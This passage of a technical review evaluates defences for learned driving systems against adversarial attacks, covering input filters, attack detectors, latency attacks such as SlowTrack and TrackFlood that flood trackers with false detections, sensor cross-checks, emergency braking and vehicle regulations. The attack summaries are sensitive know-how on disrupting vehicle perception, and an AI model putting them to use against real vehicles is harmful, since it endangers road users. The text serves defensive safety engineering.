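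Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, combine filters instead of policies, despite the title. Their software adds random noise to one copy of the observation, passes a second through an autoencoder, and reduces a third to its main patterns of variation. It then averages the three and calls a single policy once. They tested this in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, with 100 drives per setting:

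| Setting | Collisions on the highway | Collisions when merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 1% |
| Attack, no filter | 50% | 69% |
| Attack, one filter | 24–26% | 39% |
| Attack, average of three filters | 9% | 2% |

The improvement is large, but the attack was probably weak. It takes a single gradient step and does not account for the filters. Adding random noise, which does not remove the disturbance, halved the collisions on the highway, so the attack seems to depend on very exact values. The autoencoder's narrowest layer has 64 units for an input of 25 numbers, so its structure does not force it to discard anything. Mohan and colleagues do not report the filters' running time, how the car drives with the filters on and no attack, or how the filters perform against an attacker who knows about them, so three of the requirements for a vehicle remain open.

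Diffusion models are a more powerful kind of image filter. They learn to remove noise in many small steps. As a defence, the software adds noise to the camera image to mask the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes the noise. Each step runs a large network. If a step took 10 milliseconds, 50 steps would take half a second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m. The car also has several cameras, which adds to the processing. Versions with one or two steps would be faster, but any model that redraws the image may also remove a faint pedestrian in the distance. For now, diffusion models are better suited to the laboratory, where engineers can clean recorded images and check whether the driving model's plan changes.

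The spelling filter for Alpamayo's text prompt shows that cleaning can be fast and simple when the correct input is known in advance, which is not the case for a camera image.

### Detecting an attack

A detector leaves the input unchanged and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built one for a highway-env policy that chooses between five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down. The detector compares the values calculated inside the policy's network with those from normal driving, so it needs no large network of its own. It learns from 500 samples of normal driving and no examples of attacks.

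In the study by Pintor and colleagues, the attacker forced the policy to keep accelerating, slowing down or changing lanes. At the largest disturbance, most of the eleven detection methods separated attacked samples from normal ones almost perfectly. In a further test, they set the false-alarm rate to 10% and ended the drive at the first alarm, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane. The detector prevented most crashes in this test.

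At ten checks a second, a 10% false alarm rate means one false alarm every second on average. A drive in this simulator has up to 40 steps, so if the checks were independent, only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of full-length drives without an attack would finish without an alarm. Even random alarms at 10% of steps would end most drives early, which may explain some of the fall in crashes. Running the test with random alarms would show how much the detector contributes.

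A stricter threshold might work, since the detector separates the samples well. But the study has only 1,000 normal test samples, and even if none of them triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or 108 alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but would delay detection by another 0.2 seconds, or 6 m of travel.

Retraining the policy changes the internal values this detector uses, so engineers would have to refit the detector each time. The detector of Sahu and colleagues runs outside the driving model and uses only the camera images, so it can stay in place when the driving model changes, though not necessarily when the cameras change. Neither study tested an attacker who tries to both mislead the policy and avoid the alarm.

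Some attacks are easier to detect by their side effects. In the robot-car tests, replacing the steering command changed the steering but hardly affected the processing time, while delaying frames changed the processing time but hardly affected the steering. A program that monitors only the frame rate and the steering would need very little computation. It would detect an attack that makes the car react late but miss a subtle change to an image.

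### Attacks that slow the car's perception

Some attacks try to delay a vehicle's decisions until they are too late to be useful. Object detectors often propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker can slow the software by making it propose thousands of objects that do not exist.

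*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow a model down. One, SlowTrack, made camera perception 28 times slower on average and led to crashes in about 95% of simulated drives with Apollo, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Another, SlowPerception, uses a projector. Its designers report an average delay of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 75 m, and collisions in 97% of simulated drives.

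The results depend heavily on the hardware and software. In a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, SlowTrack increased the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, a factor of 43. The original study reported a factor of 454 for the tracking stage. Even with the smaller slowdown, a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels about 4 m during the delay.

The survey also describes EVADE, in which Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four attacks on the removal of duplicate boxes. The attacks did not work on a different version or size of the detector they were designed for. Monteuuis and colleagues calculated that, on a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to cause even a 100-millisecond delay. On an ordinary processor, an older detector could still take 2 seconds.

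Newer detectors avoid the problem by evaluating a fixed number of possible objects and skipping duplicate removal. But the tracker still has to compare every detection with every object it already follows. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked this step on the Jetson. The attacker prepares one pattern for each detector and adds it to every camera frame, which requires access to the video feed. The table shows how much the attack slowed detection and tracking combined, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

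| Detector and tracker | Up to 8 brightness levels per pixel | Up to 32 levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% missed | 6.90×, 62% missed |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% missed | 13.54×, 100% missed |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% missed | 1.90×, 26% missed |
| YOLOv10, BOT-SORT with camera-motion correction | 1.14×, 12% missed | 3.30×, 100% missed |

The attack caused only a modest slowdown at 8 levels, the usual limit for a disturbance that people do not notice. The tracker with camera-motion correction missed deadlines mainly because it is already slow. Even at 4 levels, where the attack added only 1% to the running time, it missed 7% of its deadlines. Spare processing time is therefore a defence, and a manufacturer loses it by using the last milliseconds for a larger model or another filter.

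How the software handles late frames matters even more. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and an attack raises the processing time to 100 milliseconds per frame. If the software processes every frame in order, it keeps falling further behind. After three seconds it is processing an image that is two seconds old, and at 30 m/s the car has moved 60 m since the camera took it. If the software instead always skips to the newest frame, which requires no machine learning, the delay stays at one or two tenths of a second.

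Gu and colleagues also tested a cap on the number of detections that reach the tracker. With RT-DETR, a cap of ten reduced the slowdown from 1.08× to 1.01×, but it let through only 42% of the detections in undisturbed images. Judging by the study's timings, detection and tracking with RT-DETR normally take about 17 milliseconds in total, so the cap saves little more than 1 millisecond, or 4 cm of travel. That saving does not justify discarding more than half of a car's detections. Some of the discarded detections may be clutter, since the cap keeps those with the highest confidence, but the study did not count how many real objects the cap removed.

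A looser cap makes more sense as a backstop against extreme floods of false detections. But the tracker keeps objects for several frames, so false ones can still accumulate, and SlowTrack worked against a different pipeline even with a limit of 500 detections per frame. An attacker who knows about the cap could also give the false objects higher confidence scores than the real ones. The cap would then remove the real cars, so an attack meant to slow the system would hide vehicles from it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains the object detector to resist such floods, so the defence's work is done during training.

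A timer can catch any remaining delay. If no fresh plan arrives within, say, 150 milliseconds, the car starts a fallback manoeuvre. Dropped frames occasionally triggered such an emergency procedure on the robot car. The timer makes a slow response safer, but it means the attacker can also stop the car by causing delays.

### Separate information and lower speed

Defences that use information the attacker cannot tamper with have the best results so far. The lidar check of Buerkle and colleagues took 12 to 18 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels at most 54 cm, and it can run alongside the main software. Emergency braking with an independent sensor also worked well, though less so against an attacker who changed the distance gradually. Neither defence depends on the internals of the driving policy, so a new policy does not invalidate it. Engineers still have to test the defence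 with each new policy, because a policy that approaches other cars differently may create situations the emergency brake handles badly.

The brake also needs its own computing time. In the *TrackFlood* tests, the tracker ran on the computer's CPU. Even with a separate radar, a brake that had to wait for the same CPU could act too late during such an attack.

Slowing down is the simplest defence. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop from 30 m/s and 39 m from 25 m/s. The lower speed shortens the stop by 17 m, as much as reacting almost 0.6 seconds sooner would. Few of the filters and detectors above could make a comparable difference. Lower speed also weakened the stop-sign attacks.

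The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false. An emergency stop 3.6 times an hour would be dangerous on a motorway. Slowing at 1 m/s² for two seconds takes the car from 30 to 28 m/s, which passengers would hardly notice. A car could slow this gently after a single alarm, leave a larger gap if the alarms continue, and brake hard only when an independent sensor detects an obstacle. If the doubt persisted, it would look for a safe place to stop. An attacker could still slow the car by causing alarms, but would gain much less than from an immediate stop. Neither Pintor and colleagues nor Sahu and colleagues tested a gentler response than stopping.

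### What rules and standards ask for

Current rules require manufacturers to manage these risks but do not prescribe a defence. UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test its countermeasures. Its list of example threats deals mainly with servers, communication links, software updates and stored data, and does not clearly cover a printed pattern beside the road. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release. The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems would require a safety management system, a documented safety case, tests and reports on incidents in service. The responsible UN working party approved the draft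 in January 2026, with a vote by its parent forum scheduled for June 2026. None of the three texts sets a maximum success rate for attacks or a maximum delay for a defence, so manufacturers must choose and justify these limits themselves.

### What belongs in the car

The table compares the defences by what they cost on the road and by the most realistic kind of test behind them.

| Defence | Cost while driving | Most realistic test | Main weakness |
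|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No extra model calls, sometimes lower speed | Policy alone | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Lipschitz-limited network | No extra model calls | Policy alone, in games and control tasks | Little protection where the decision is close |
| Ensemble of models | One call per model | Image classifiers | Shared weaknesses, cost for large models |
| Randomised smoothing | 100 or more calls per decision | Policy alone | Noise spoils normal driving |
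| Input cleaning | Under 1 ms for short lists, far more for images | Policy alone | Attackers who know the filter |
| Attack detector | Under 1 ms, plus false alarms | Full simulation, without control of the car | New or adaptive attacks |
| Agreement between sensors | 12–18 ms, alongside the main software | Full simulation | Attacks on both sensors, shared blind spots |
| Independent emergency braking | A separate sensor, needless stops | Full simulation | Steering attacks, late braking |
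| Cap on detections | Under 1 ms | Recorded video on vehicle-class hardware | Can remove real objects |
| Slowing down | Journey time | Full simulation | Attackers can provoke it |

Independent emergency braking, comparison between sensors, a timer and a rule to use the newest frame are practical now. They need little enough computation to run in real time, and engineers can understand and retest them without retraining a driving model. Detectors can also run in the car, as long as a single alarm only slows the car slightly and saves a recording for engineers to examine.

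Manufacturers should use adversarial training during development and keep the resulting policy only if it still drives well without an attack. The learned attackers may be even more useful than the training method, because a company can retrain them against each new version of the policy and block its release if they expose more failures than before. Smoothing and diffusion models can support the same tests. Lipschitz-limited networks would be attractive in a car because they add so little computation, but researchers must first show that they can drive.

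Adding more defences does not always make a car safer. Three detectors that each give 3.6 false alarms an hour produce up to 10.8 an hour if any of them can trigger a response. Defences can also interfere with each other, as the command limits and the simulated driver apparently did in the OpenPilot tests. Four defences can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and a simulator can test each one against the same attacks. If the budget allows only one addition to a car with a learned driver, the evidence favours a brake with its own sensor and processor. That brake would not stop an attack on the steering, so a second addition should check the car's planned path against position data that does not come from the cameras.
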